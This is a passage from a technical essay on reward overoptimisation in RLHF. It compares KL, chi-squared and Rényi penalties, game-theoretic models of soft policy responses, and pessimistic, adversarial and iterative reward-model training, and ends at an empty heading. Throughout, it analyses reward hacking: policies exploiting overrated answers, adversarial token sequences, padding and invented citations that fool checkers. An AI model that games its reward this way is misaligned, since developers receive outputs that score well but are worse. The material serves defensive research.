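The KL divergence penalizes rare exploits only lightly because it averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's answers. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. A policy that always gives the exploit in the three-answer example has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 999.

Penalizing chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence makes extreme scores much harder to reach. The rise in average score is at most the standard deviation of the reference policy's scores times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. In the table of heavy-tailed scores, the KL divergence falls from 0.60 to 0.00015 nats while the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100. But the bound is useful only if the standard deviation is finite. If P(X > t) shrinks as t^(−1.5), the same construction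 also drives the chi-squared divergence to zero, so this penalty fails too when the tails are that heavy.

Zhang and colleagues give the policy with the highest average score for a limited chi-squared divergence:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · max(r(y) − t, 0)

A tighter limit means a lower threshold t. Above the threshold, an answer's weight grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. In the three-answer example, t = 0 yields 98% good answers and 2% exploits, with a true value of 0.96 at 2.31 nats. The best KL penalty reached a true value of only 0.485. The improvement depends on the exploit scoring only modestly higher than the good answer, since an exploit that scored 100 would make up half the answers at the same threshold.

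Several papers report that chi-squared penalties also work better in practice. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting. They change one line of direct preference optimisation to make it use a chi-squared penalty, and prove that this version needs only enough data about the kinds of answers a good policy gives. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties in five environments, including RLHF, using the best coefficient for each. Chi-squared often, but not always, beat KL. For best-of-n, Aminian and colleagues cite other researchers' proof that a fixed reward error leads to overoptimisation at large n, along with a chi-squared remedy.

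Zhang and colleagues tested *Rényi divergences*, a family that includes KL at order 1 and ln(1 + chi-squared) at order 2. Higher orders penalize large ratios more. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps and used a second reward model as the gold standard. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserved the ranking of the scores. The gold score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with orders 2 to 10. The token attack also produced a plateau with orders 2 and 4 and a fall with KL.

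These runs do not separate the effect of the penalty's type from that of its strength. The coefficient was 1 throughout, and a higher-order Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence for any given policy, so the higher orders penalised every departure from the reference policy at least as heavily. A larger KL coefficient might have achieved some of the same benefit. For tails lighter than any power law, the theory behind the experiment bounds the proxy score but not the true value.

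Limiting a Rényi divergence also differs from penalising it. In the heavy-tailed example, a policy that always gives answers scoring above 10,000 has a Rényi divergence of 18.4 nats at every order, the same as its KL divergence. A Rényi penalty with a fixed coefficient would therefore fail in the same way as a KL penalty. A chi-squared penalty without the logarithm would subtract about 100 million times its coefficient.

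Kwa and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard: bounding the scores or transforming them so that their tails become light. This rules out catastrophic Goodhart but not the ordinary rise and fall in true value, and it can distort the goal when true values are extreme. An agent that trades shares, for example, would receive much the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Stricter penalties also suppress good answers that are rare. If the reference policy finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a policy that always gives that proof has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference, but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. A penalty based on probability ratios would be the same for an equally rare exploit with the same score.

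## Which reward model is best against a policy that responds softly

The designer chooses the reward model before the policy responds, so she can take the response into account. The best reward model against a policy that fully best-responds can be a poor one against a policy that stays close to the reference policy.

### The designer's best commitment

Let π_r be the policy that results from optimising the reward model r, such as the maximiser of the penalised objective at a given β. In these terms, a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is a reward model, together with its π_r, that attains

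max over r of E_{π_r}[v(y)]

where r ranges over the reward models open to the designer. The formula needs no second maximum for breaking ties, because only one policy maximises the penalised objective.

Rahman and colleagues prove that the leader always has such a best commitment when the follower gives a logit response. The response changes continuously with the commitment, so the leader's payoff does too, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a maximum. The argument also applies to RLHF if the scores are bounded. Without a bound, the designer could keep bringing the true value closer to 1 by raising the scores of good answers, but it would never reach 1 because the policy always gives other answers some probability.

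Chen, Wang and Yang (2023), in *Actions Speak What You Want*, study a multi-step version of the game in which the follower maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. The follower's response is again unique, although the leader may have several equally good commitments. Their leader cannot see the follower's reward and has to infer it from the follower's choices. In RLHF, the designer writes the follower's reward herself but lacks a reliable measure of v, her own payoff.

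### Two reward models whose ranking reverses

Call the reward model in the running example A, and compare it with a more cautious one, B.

| Kind of answer | Reference probability | True value | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Model B no longer overrates exploits, but it gives good answers only a small lead. A designer who expected a full best response would choose B, because B results in a true value of 1 and A in −1. The choice is different for many softer responses.

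| Response | True value with A | True value with B |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, 1/β = 1 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| KL penalty, 1/β = 3 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| KL penalty, 1/β = 4 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| KL penalty, 1/β = 5 | −0.19 | 0.33 |
| KL penalty, 1/β = 10 | −0.99 | 0.69 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Full best response | −1 | 1 |

At 1/β = 3, the policy trained on B gives exploits less than 0.1% of the time, but 79% of its answers are still ordinary. B scores good answers only 0.3 points above ordinary ones, which multiplies the odds of a good answer over an ordinary one by 2.5, while A's one-point gap multiplies them by 20. The policy trained on A gives exploits 12% of the time but good answers 60% of the time, so A is the better reward model at this setting. B becomes better once 1/β passes a value just below 4, which mirror descent with a step size of 0.1 and no penalty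 would reach at about step 40.

B does best under best-of-n at every n above 1. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so B's small lead does not hurt its results. B's only ranking error is to tie exploits with ordinary answers.

The reversal under a KL penalty depends on using the same β for both models. With A, the true value never exceeds 0.485, while with B it approaches 1 as β shrinks. A designer who could tune β separately for each reward model would therefore choose B. Comparing two reward models at the same β partly compares the scales of their scores. For example, multiplying B's scores by 10/3 gives a third model, C, which scores good answers 1 and everything else 0. At 1/β = 3, C gives a true value of 0.69, higher than either A or B.

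A designer may also be unsure how strong the response will be, because it depends on the number of steps and on any normalisation of the scores. Suppose training could be equivalent to 1/β = 3 or 1/β = 10. Choosing B over A loses 0.27 in the first case and gains 1.68 in the second. B is the safer choice unless she is confident that the response will be weak.

### Why a moderate response can be the hardest case

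If A and B are the only options, then as the response gets stronger, the best true value the designer can achieve rises to 0.485 near 1/β = 2.9, falls to 0.27 where the ranking switches, and then climbs towards 1.

The defender's payoff shows a similar dip in Rahman and colleagues' network game, where she did worse against an error-prone attacker than against a perfect one. She places decoys, planning optimally for each level of attacker precision λ, and the attacker then picks a target. Her payoff was −47.34 at λ = 0.1, fell to its lowest point of −51.19 at λ = 0.5, recovered to −49.88 at λ = 2 and came within 0.02 of the full-best-response value of −48.94 at λ = 500. A moderately imprecise attacker is the most dangerous because it chooses targets better than a nearly random one but is less predictable than a precise one, which the defender can steer towards a target of her choosing.

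An RLHF designer can multiply all the scores by a number between 0 and 1, which has the same effect as raising β. A stronger response then never leaves her worse off, because she can shrink the scores to recover the weaker one. She would hold A at its peak of 0.485 until B matched it, at a 1/β of about 7.2. The defender cannot rescale the attacker's payoffs, because they depend on the network's vulnerabilities and the resources each attack requires. Under best-of-n, shrinking the scores has no effect, so the designer would have to lower n instead.

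### Ties and the value that the leader actually gets

As the follower becomes more precise, the value of the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium approaches that of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Rahman and colleagues prove this for any finite two-player game with a logit follower, provided the leader has commitments that give the follower a unique best response and come arbitrarily close to the strong Stackelberg value. In RLHF, this condition holds if the designer can score some of the best answers slightly above everything else.

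The theorem is about the value of the game, and the commitments themselves need not converge. A strong Stackelberg commitment can do badly even against an almost perfect follower, because a logit follower gives tied options equal probability however precise it is. Let T be the set of options that tie for the follower's best, and D_t the leader's payoff if the follower picks option t. The favourable tie-breaking rule values the commitment at the largest D_t. Against an ever more precise logit follower, the leader's payoff approaches the average of the D_t. The shortfall is

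max over t in T of D_t − average over t in T of D_t

Such ties are common because the leader improves her payoff by pushing the follower to the point where it is about to switch options. At that point, two or more options are equally good for the follower.

In a game with 16 network nodes, the strong Stackelberg commitment left five targets exactly tied: three servers with the Log4Shell flaw and two gateways with the Ripple20 flaws. The commitment was worth −76.92 with ties broken in the defender's favour, but the defender got between −77.41 and −77.45 against logit attackers. When Rahman and colleagues scored the flaws' severity with an older system, nine targets tied and the shortfall was about 17 points, as described earlier.

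A KL-penalised policy instead splits ties in proportion to reference probability, so a tied exploit does little harm if it is rare in the reference policy. In the earlier example of an exploit that ties with a good answer, the shortfall is only 0.02, whereas an even split between the two kinds of answer would make it 1.

Reference probabilities also keep the split from depending on how the options are listed. A follower that weighted every possible text equally would favour the kind of answer with the most wordings. Under a KL penalty, extra wordings only divide the probability that the reference policy already gives to that kind of answer.

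A very small difference in scores barely changes how often the policy produces the exploit. At β = 1/3, scoring the exploit 0.999 instead of 1 would change the odds against it from 99 to 1 to about 99.3 to 1. To make the exploit ten times rarer relative to good answers, the designer would need a score gap of 2.3β, or 0.77 points.

### How much planning for a soft response gains

To test what happens when the defender misjudges the attacker, Rahman and colleagues paired each of six assumed values of λ with each of six true values in four games. The quantal commitment did better than the strong Stackelberg one in all 144 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. In the 16-node game with newer severity scores, the margins ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points on a payoff of about −77, or less than 1%.

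The paper's headline gains are much larger, at 46% to 175%, but they come from a separate test of 25 parameter settings and are hard to reconcile with the other results. The test includes the default settings, for which the reported pattern implies a gain of more than 77%. Even in the 16-node game with the larger shortfall, moving from about −80 to the quantal value of −65.5 is an improvement of only 18%. The payoffs were rebuilt and rescaled for each setting, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the researchers themselves call the absolute margins modest. The evidence for the direction of the advantage is stronger than the evidence for its size.

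The advantage also held when the model of the attacker was wrong. A single commitment planned for λ = 2 was tested against 18 simulated attackers, including some that were not logit. It scored higher than the strong Stackelberg commitment against 12 of them and 0.12 to 0.24 points lower against four, which put most or all of their probability on one target. Against an attacker that resolved near-ties in the way worst for the defender, it scored up to 1.08 points higher.

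Planning for a soft response risked little here because the two commitments protected almost the same nodes. It risked much more in Milec and colleagues' card game, and the choice between A and B is more like that game. If a designer picks A because she expects 1/β = 3, but the policy fully best-responds, she ends up 2 points worse off than with B.

### What a designer who knew the true values would do

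A KL penalty does not limit which policies a designer can produce, as long as they give every answer that the reference policy can give some probability. To obtain a target policy π, she can use the inversion behind direct preference optimisation and set

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Each answer's weight in the formula for π* is then π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = π(y). These weights already add up to one, so π* is exactly the target.

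Suppose she wants 99% good answers, 0.99% ordinary ones and 0.01% exploits, with β = 1/3. If scores are shifted so that ordinary answers get 0, the formula gives good answers 2.27 and exploits 0.74. The resulting policy has a true value of 0.99. Exploits outscore ordinary answers despite being worse, because the reference policy produces them so rarely that they need little discouragement. Scores that produce an excellent policy can therefore be poor estimates of true value.

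Bounded scores restrict her more. The formula for π* implies that raising the score of answer y changes the average true value V at the rate

(1/β) π(y) (v(y) − V)

Raising an answer's score therefore helps exactly when the answer is better than the policy's current average. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, the best reward model gives 1 to every answer better than the resulting average and 0 to every answer worse than it. In the example, this is model C, whatever the value of β. Under full best response, B and C are both optimal.

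The pass mark can depend on the response strength when true values are more finely graded. Suppose a few very rare answers have a true value of 0.5. The policy's average passes 0.5 when 1/β reaches about 2.2. Below that strength, these answers should score 1 because they are better than the policy's average, and above it they should score 0.

The same rate shows which scoring errors are most worth fixing. With model A at 1/β = 3, raising the score of good answers by 0.01 adds about 0.009 to the true value, while lowering the exploit's score by 0.01 adds about 0.005. At 1/β = 5, when the policy gives few ordinary answers, the two corrections add about the same amount. Under full best response, correcting either score by 0.01 would have no effect, because the exploit would still have the highest score.

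The designer cannot write down β ln(π/π_ref) without knowing how likely the target policy is to give every possible answer, and she cannot build C without knowing which answers are exploits. She also needs a reward model that can tell exploits from good answers, since a network gives similar scores to answers it cannot distinguish. If she lowers the scores of everything that looks suspicious, good answers lose points too, and she ends up with something like B. The trade-off between A and B exists because she cannot lower the scores of exploits alone.

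### Planning for the worst near-best response

Instead of modelling how the follower errs, the leader can prepare for any small error. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, let the follower choose any option less than δ below its best, and assume that it picks the one worst for the leader. For a reward designer, a *robust Stackelberg equilibrium* is then a reward model that attains

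max over r of [ min of v(y) over answers with r(y) > max r − δ ]

The strict inequality guarantees that a best commitment exists. Gan and colleagues give a small game in which, if options exactly δ below the best also counted, the leader could keep improving her commitment without ever reaching a best one.

Model B has a robust value of 1 for any δ up to 0.3, because only good answers score within 0.3 of its maximum reward. When δ is above 0.3, ordinary answers and exploits also fall within range, and the value immediately drops to −1. Model A has a robust value of −1 at every δ.

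Gan and colleagues show when a leader can avoid such jumps. They define the *inducibility gap*, Δ, as the largest margin by which the leader can make any follower response she chooses the follower's best. If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with the strong Stackelberg value. To prove this, they mix the strong Stackelberg commitment with one that makes the same follower response best by a margin of Δ. Giving the second commitment a weight of δ/Δ makes that response best by at least δ, so the follower has no other near-best option. The leader's value also changes continuously with δ while δ is below Δ, but it can jump once δ reaches Δ.

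A designer who could score every answer freely between 0 and 1 would have an inducibility gap of 1. But if her reward model gives two answers the same score whatever its parameters, she cannot make either of them strictly best, and the gap cannot be positive. The guarantee then no longer holds for any δ above zero, however small the follower's errors.

Robust commitments are also much harder to compute than strong Stackelberg ones. Gan and colleagues prove that finding a robust commitment within 1/(2n) of the best is NP-hard, where n here is the number of follower options. Their exact algorithm takes time exponential in n, and their approximate one takes time that grows somewhat faster than any polynomial. The problem is hard because one mixed commitment affects the appeal of every option at once. A designer who knew the true values and could set each score separately would not have this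 difficulty, since C is already robust for any δ up to 1.

The first of two problems with applying the idea to a KL-penalised policy is that such a policy does not give only near-best answers, even when its average score is close to the maximum. If the average shortfall is g, then at most a share g/δ of its answers are δ or more below the top. With B at 1/β = 3, the average shortfall is 0.236, so for δ = 0.3 up to 79% of the answers could lie outside the robust guarantee, and in this case 79% do.

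The second problem arises with long, improbable exploits. The designer may not know g, but she can bound it by β ln(1/p), where p is the reference probability of the top-scored answer. Kwa and colleagues found a token sequence with probability e^(−1340), for which the bound at β = 0.1 is 134 points. If she used this bound as δ, she would have to treat every possible answer as near-best and prepare for the worst of them. Yet a KL-penalised policy would almost never give that sequence, because its low probability outweighs its lead in score. The robust approach is useful when the designer knows nothing about how the follower errs, but here it discards the reference probabilities, which would help her a great deal in predicting which exploits to expect.

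### Noisy responses in strategic classification

Researchers have studied the downsides of assuming full best response most directly in *strategic classification*, where people adapt to the rule that judges them. For example, a lender sets a credit score cut-off and applicants try to raise their scores. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, note that the rule with the lowest error after people have responded can be seen as a Stackelberg equilibrium.

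Suppose applicants with a credit score of 600 or above are qualified, and gaining up to 20 points to pass is worthwhile for everyone. If all applicants respond fully, the lender's best cut-off is 620, because exactly those who started at 600 or above will reach it. If some applicants do not respond, a cut-off of 620 turns away qualified people who stayed between 600 and 619.

In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove a general version of this for rules with a single cut-off. They consider every model of behaviour in which people never spend more on passing than it is worth to them, and never do worse when the cut-off falls. Under mild assumptions, full best response leads to the highest optimal cut-off of all these models, and therefore to the highest *social burden*, the average cost to qualified people of passing.

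They also argue that people do not respond fully. If everyone did, applicants would cluster at the cut-off and leave a gap just below it. Credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly used 620 as the cut-off for prime loans, show no such pattern, although lenders may also have used other information or other cut-offs. A field experiment in Kenya offers more direct evidence. Participants who saw the exact decision rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts.

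In their alternative, *noisy response*, each person responds fully to a slightly wrong version of the rule, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. In simulations, the optimal cut-off and the social burden both fell as σ rose. With noisy responses, there is also a stable cut-off, one that remains optimal for the behaviour it produces. No stable cut-off exists if even a small share of people never respond while the rest respond fully.

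Noise of this kind is different from a KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its earlier behaviour without adding noise to the scores it receives. But in both cases, a designer who assumes full best response may choose a needlessly strict rule. For example, if she picks B at 1/β = 3, good answers get too little reward. In RLHF the opposite mistake can be worse, because a lenient reward model such as A fails badly when the response turns out to be strong.

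### Pessimistic reward models with and without a KL penalty

One experiment produced a reversal much like the one between A and B. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

(average score of best-of-n answers − average score of reference answers) + w · (error in predicting human comparisons)

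where w is a fixed weight. The first part lowers the scores of whatever best-of-n selects. The second part keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons. An exploit that no comparison covers can lose its high score freely, while a good answer that people clearly preferred should keep its lead. A good answer that no comparison supports may lose points as well.

The experiments tested the method on summarising online posts, with one-billion-parameter Pythia models as both policy and reward model. The policies were trained with PPO, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judged how often the policy's summary was better than one written by a person.

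| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The ordinary reward model did better than the pessimistic one with the KL penalty but far worse without it. The pessimistic model also did better with best-of-n, at every n tested.

| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
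|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Pessimistic | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

In all three settings, the better reward model is the one we would expect from the A and B example. The collapse to 7.2% is too large to be noise in the evaluation. The ordinary model's 4.2-point advantage under a penalty is less certain, because Xu and colleagues report no error bars and only one penalised result for each reward model.

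The experiment's result may also have a different explanation from the example's. In the example, B does worse under a penalty because its small scores barely move the policy, which ends up 0.06 nats from the reference, compared with 1.36 for A. In the experiment, the policy trained on the pessimistic model moved slightly further than the other policy, so small scores are unlikely to be the whole reason for its lower win rate. Pessimistic fine-tuning may also have made some of the reward model's rankings less accurate among answers close to the reference policy.

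With each reward model at its better setting, the results were close, at 40.8% and 40.2%. On this task the pessimistic model mainly removed the need for a KL penalty and did little to raise the best result. Its advantage was clearer on a second task, completing film reviews with positive sentiment, where the model that supplied the training labels was also used to evaluate the results. The policy trained by PPO on the pessimistic reward without a penalty scored 98.3% on that task, compared with 91.8% for ordinary PPO with a penalty and 95.0% for direct preference optimisation.

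The unpenalised policy did well at 114 nats from the reference, so a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. Xu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too pessimistic about some good policies because they are far from the reference. But their theoretical guarantee covers best-of-n, not PPO. It compares the pessimistic choice with any other best-of-n policy that the comparison data cover well, and assumes that the model can represent the true reward. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but it includes a factor of (1 + e^R)² for scores between −R and R. For R = 5 that factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is of little use for a dataset of ordinary size.

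Adversarial training targets the exploits more narrowly. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) alter existing answers by swapping characters or words, replacing tokens that strongly affect the score, or inserting irrelevant sentences. They penalise the reward model whenever the altered answer outscores the original. They also perturb the model's internal representation of the text and train the model to keep preferring the better answer. The paper reports that reward models trained with a combination of these methods reduced reward hacking in RLHF and produced better-aligned language models.

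If this training lowers exploits without lowering good answers, it moves a reward model from A towards C, which is an improvement at every response strength, so no ranking reversal would arise. But it can only correct the kinds of exploit that the researchers thought to generate. Their tests for edited answers search through up to 512 rounds of edits for a version that beats the preferred answer, and they do not require the result to be likely under any reference policy. Resistance to such garbled text matters most when a policy can move far from its starting point. Inserted sentences are a more realistic threat under a KL penalty, since a language model can write them without producing improbable text.

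## Retraining the reward model when both sides respond only in part

In the previous sections, the reward model stayed frozen while the policy trained. In *iterative RLHF*, developers collect new comparisons of the policy's own answers, refit the reward model to them, train the policy further on the new scores, and repeat. A refit can correct an exploit once people have seen it. In the three-answer example, about 1 in 1,000 answers from the reference policy is an exploit, compared with about 123 in 1,000 from a policy trained at 1/β = 3.

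Like the policy, the reward model usually responds only in part, because developers often give it a few gradient steps on recent data instead of fitting it from scratch. The outcome of the loop therefore depends on the soft responses of both.

### Where two soft responses meet

In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player's strategy is the soft response to the other's. With a KL penalty on both players, strategies π and ρ form such an equilibrium when

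π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(u(a, ρ)/β) and ρ(b) ∝ ρ_ref(b) exp(w(b, π)/β)

where u(a, ρ) is the first player's expected payoff from option a against ρ, and w(b, π) is the second player's expected payoff from option b against π.

Suppose a policy has two tricks, padding its answer and inventing a citation, and a checker can look for only one in each answer. The checker earns 1 point for catching padding, 2 for catching an invented citation and nothing for a miss, and the policy loses whatever the checker earns. These payoffs come from a version of Matching Pennies in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026). In the table, any player with a penalty is penalised for moving away from an even mix of its two options.

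| β | Checker looks for padding | Policy pads | Checker's average payoff | Checker's payoff if the policy fully best-responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 64% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 64% | 69% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| No penalty | 67% | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last row is the Nash equilibrium, where both players fully best-respond to each other. At β = 1 the checker seems to do slightly better than at equilibrium, but only because the policy responds softly. If the policy fully best-responded, it would always pad, and the checker's payoff would fall to 0.48.

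### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota and colleagues designed *magnetic mirror descent* to find such equilibria. Each player uses the update described earlier for a policy with both a KL penalty and a step limit, but with expected payoffs against the opponent's current policy in place of the frozen scores. These payoffs change at every step because the opponent is learning too. The "magnet" is the reference policy, and each update pulls the player's policy back toward it.

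Without the magnet, the policy shifts to whichever trick the checker neglects, the checker follows, and the two circle the equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues note that simultaneous gradient steps are known to cycle or diverge in this case, however small the steps. In a zero-sum game, the effects that the two players have on each other's incentives cancel exactly, so only the KL penalties pull them towards the equilibrium.

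Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with a step size η of at most β/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. Each step divides a bound on the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policies by 1 + βη. In the example, L is 2, so with the largest allowed step size the bound halves about every three steps at β = 1 and about every 278 steps at β = 0.1. A weaker penalty leaves less for a full best responder to exploit, but the guaranteed speed of convergence falls roughly in proportion to β².

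The limit is a quantal response equilibrium. As Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out in *NashDreamer*, the exploitability of such an equilibrium (what players could gain by fully best-responding) is generally above zero. In the example, the shortfall bound for KL-penalised policies limits this gain to β ln 2 per player, or 0.69 points at β = 1. The policy could actually gain 0.20 points at that β.

In zero-sum games, developers can remove the remaining exploitability by gradually lowering β or by periodically resetting the magnet to the current policy, as Regularized Nash Dynamics does. With β = 1, three resets raise the checker's payoff against a full best responder from 0.48 to 0.66, although later resets overshoot before play settles. If the reward model were frozen, the same resets would only make the policy pursue exploits more strongly.

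A fixed magnet has the advantage of limiting how far play can drift. Kubicek and colleagues prove that the two players' combined distance from their magnets ends up at most ε/β nats, where ε is the exploitability of the magnet policies in the original game.

### Why a reward model breaks the guarantee

The checker gains exactly when the policy loses. A reward model is instead trained to minimise its prediction error, so a refit can sometimes improve both its objective and the policy's. Raising the score of an underrated good answer, for example, helps both, while lowering an exploit's score helps only the reward model. Their effects on each other's incentives therefore no longer cancel, and a penalty on each side may be too weak to stabilise the two models.

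Suppose one player chooses a number a to maximise 3ab − a²/2, and the other chooses b to maximise 3ab − b²/2. The squared penalty makes each player's objective strongly concave (curved downwards everywhere), so each player has a single best choice. But that choice is three times the other player's number, so any small departure from the equilibrium at zero grows as the players respond to each other.

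The theorem also uses exact expected payoffs, whereas RLHF estimates them from samples. It assumes that both players choose probabilities over a set of options, but a reward model has millions of parameters and a loss that is generally not convex. The reward model's softness comes from an incomplete fit rather than from random choice. The closest equivalent in RLHF to a quantal response equilibrium is a point where the policy gives its soft response to the current scores and further refitting the reward model on the policy's answers would not change those scores.

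### A policy that anticipates the refit

In the game that Gauthier and colleagues study, where the policy leads, the policy has parameters θ and the reward model responds with the parameters φ*(θ) that minimise its loss L on the policy's answers. If J is the average score minus the KL penalty, the full effect of changing the policy is

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as frozen. The second, which they call *parameter steering*, multiplies the effect of the reward model's parameters on the average score by the effect of the policy on those parameters. To find the latter, they differentiate the condition that the loss has zero slope at φ*:

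dφ*/dθ = −[∂²L/∂φ²]⁻¹ ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

A simple case shows why the second term can protect against exploits. Suppose the reward model fits true values by squared error and can add a freely adjustable constant to every score. After a full refit, the average score of the policy's answers must equal their average true value, because otherwise changing the constant would reduce the error. A policy trained to account for the refit therefore maximises average true value minus the KL penalty, and exploits bring it no lasting gain. The argument does not extend directly to pairwise comparisons, because the constant cancels out.

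Standard iterative RLHF drops the second term and trains the policy toward whatever the current reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure *alignment collapse*. They say that retraining on the exploits reinforces the reward model's errors, but in their more detailed account, by the time retraining corrects one overrated region, the policy has moved to another. The second mechanism is more plausible if people's labels are accurate.

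The mechanism also needs a reward model that cannot fix each error separately. If each score could be adjusted independently and every answer appeared in the data, a full refit would recover the true values and the steering term would be zero.

Their simulations support this. The policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and true value peaked sharply at one target. With a small reward model (two layers of 32 units each), standard training approached the target and then drifted away. Widening both layers to 256 units largely eliminated the drift. Keeping all past data also let standard training approach the target, but increasing the number of stored examples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

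Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation*, adds an estimate of the missing term to each answer's score. For squared error the estimate is

−(r(y) − v(y)) · ‖∂r(y)/∂φ‖²

so overrated answers lose points and underrated ones gain them, most of all where retraining would change the score quickly. This formula requires the true value. A second version, called lookahead, instead infers the error from how the reward model's predictions changed at its last update.

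### The results on Llama-3.2-1B

Gauthier and colleagues also tested the method on a language model. In each of 500 rounds, a policy based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote eight short answers to one prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on the answer with the highest score, with or without a correction. They then retrained the last layer of the reward model on a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen copy of Llama, which also supplied the preferences. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

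| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using the true preferences, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% win rate is weak evidence that anticipating the refit helps. The winning policy used the true preferences to choose among the eight answers, which the standard policy could not do. The experiment also defined an answer's true value by how predictable it was under the frozen Llama, so the correction may work partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point. Some of the paper's sample answers are simple refusals, which a judge looking for false claims may rate above a confident mistake.

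The lookahead comparison is fairer, since neither policy used the true preferences to choose answers. The advantage it shows is small, and the reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method had only one training run, so the test measures variation between questions but not between runs. The evaluation also omits the untrained Llama, so it can't show whether standard training made the policy worse.

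### What a partial refit changes

In their theory, Gauthier and colleagues assume that the reward model reaches the unique minimum of its loss after every policy change. Their Llama experiment was far from this, since the reward model took one gradient step on its last layer for every four comparisons. In the ten-dimensional simulation, they checked the curvature of the loss at 81 points during training, and the assumption that guarantees a unique minimum failed at all of them.

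Suppose a refit removes only a fraction f of the scoring error on each answer. The refitted score is then f·v + (1 − f)·r, a mixture of the true value and the old score. In the three-answer example, the exploit's score becomes 2 − 3f while a good answer keeps its score of 1. If f is below one-third, the exploit still has the highest score, so even a policy optimized in anticipation of the refit is rewarded most for giving it.

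A partial refit need not change where the loop can settle. Suppose the reward model's loss is convex. If a gradient step on the policy's current answers leaves the model unchanged, the loss is already at a minimum, so a full refit would leave the model unchanged too. Partial refitting mainly affects how long errors last and which answers the policy gives in the meantime. When a neural network's loss has several minima, those interim answers can also determine which one the reward model reaches.

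### Training a reward model against an adversary

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a generator and a process reward model together. A *process reward model* judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The generator rewrites a correct step of a maths solution, trying to make it wrong in a way the reward model will still accept. It earns 1 point if it succeeds, gets 0 if the reward model catches the error and loses 1 if the step is still correct. The reward model earns 1 point for each correct judgement and loses 1 for each mistake. The game is not zero-sum, because both players lose a point when the generator leaves a step correct and the reward model rejects it.

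Both players were 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained by PPO, with a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness, each with a coefficient of 0.01. The two took turns, each making five gradient updates at a time. Training used *optimistic* gradients, which factor in the previous gradient to dampen cycling. Half of the reward model's training data was correct steps, and the rest came from current and past generators, so that the model would still detect old errors.

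The generator's errors became subtler. In a problem about dice, it miscounted the odd faces at first, and much later it averaged two probabilities that needed different weights. Juneja and colleagues report that using the reward model to guide four larger language models on five maths benchmarks gave an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest trained alternative, but the gain calculated from the individual benchmark scores is only about 2.3 points. One of the averages reported for the alternative, 72.6%, cannot be right, because the five scores it summarises have a mean of 79.9%.

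Gemma-3-12B also reached 86.8% on the MATH500 benchmark when trained with the reward model, compared with 83.0% with the alternative reward model and 80.0% when rewarded only for correct final answers.

Removing the randomness bonus lowered average accuracy from 85.2% to 80.9%, and removing the optimistic gradients lowered it to 79.2%. These results suggest that stabilising the game matters in practice, but the proof that training converges has a gap. Each player's penalty makes that player's own objective strongly concave, and the proof relies on this to conclude that the whole game is stable, but the example with a and b shows that this does not follow. Juneja and colleagues do not claim to have found the equilibrium.

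### How a KL penalty can hide exploits from retraining

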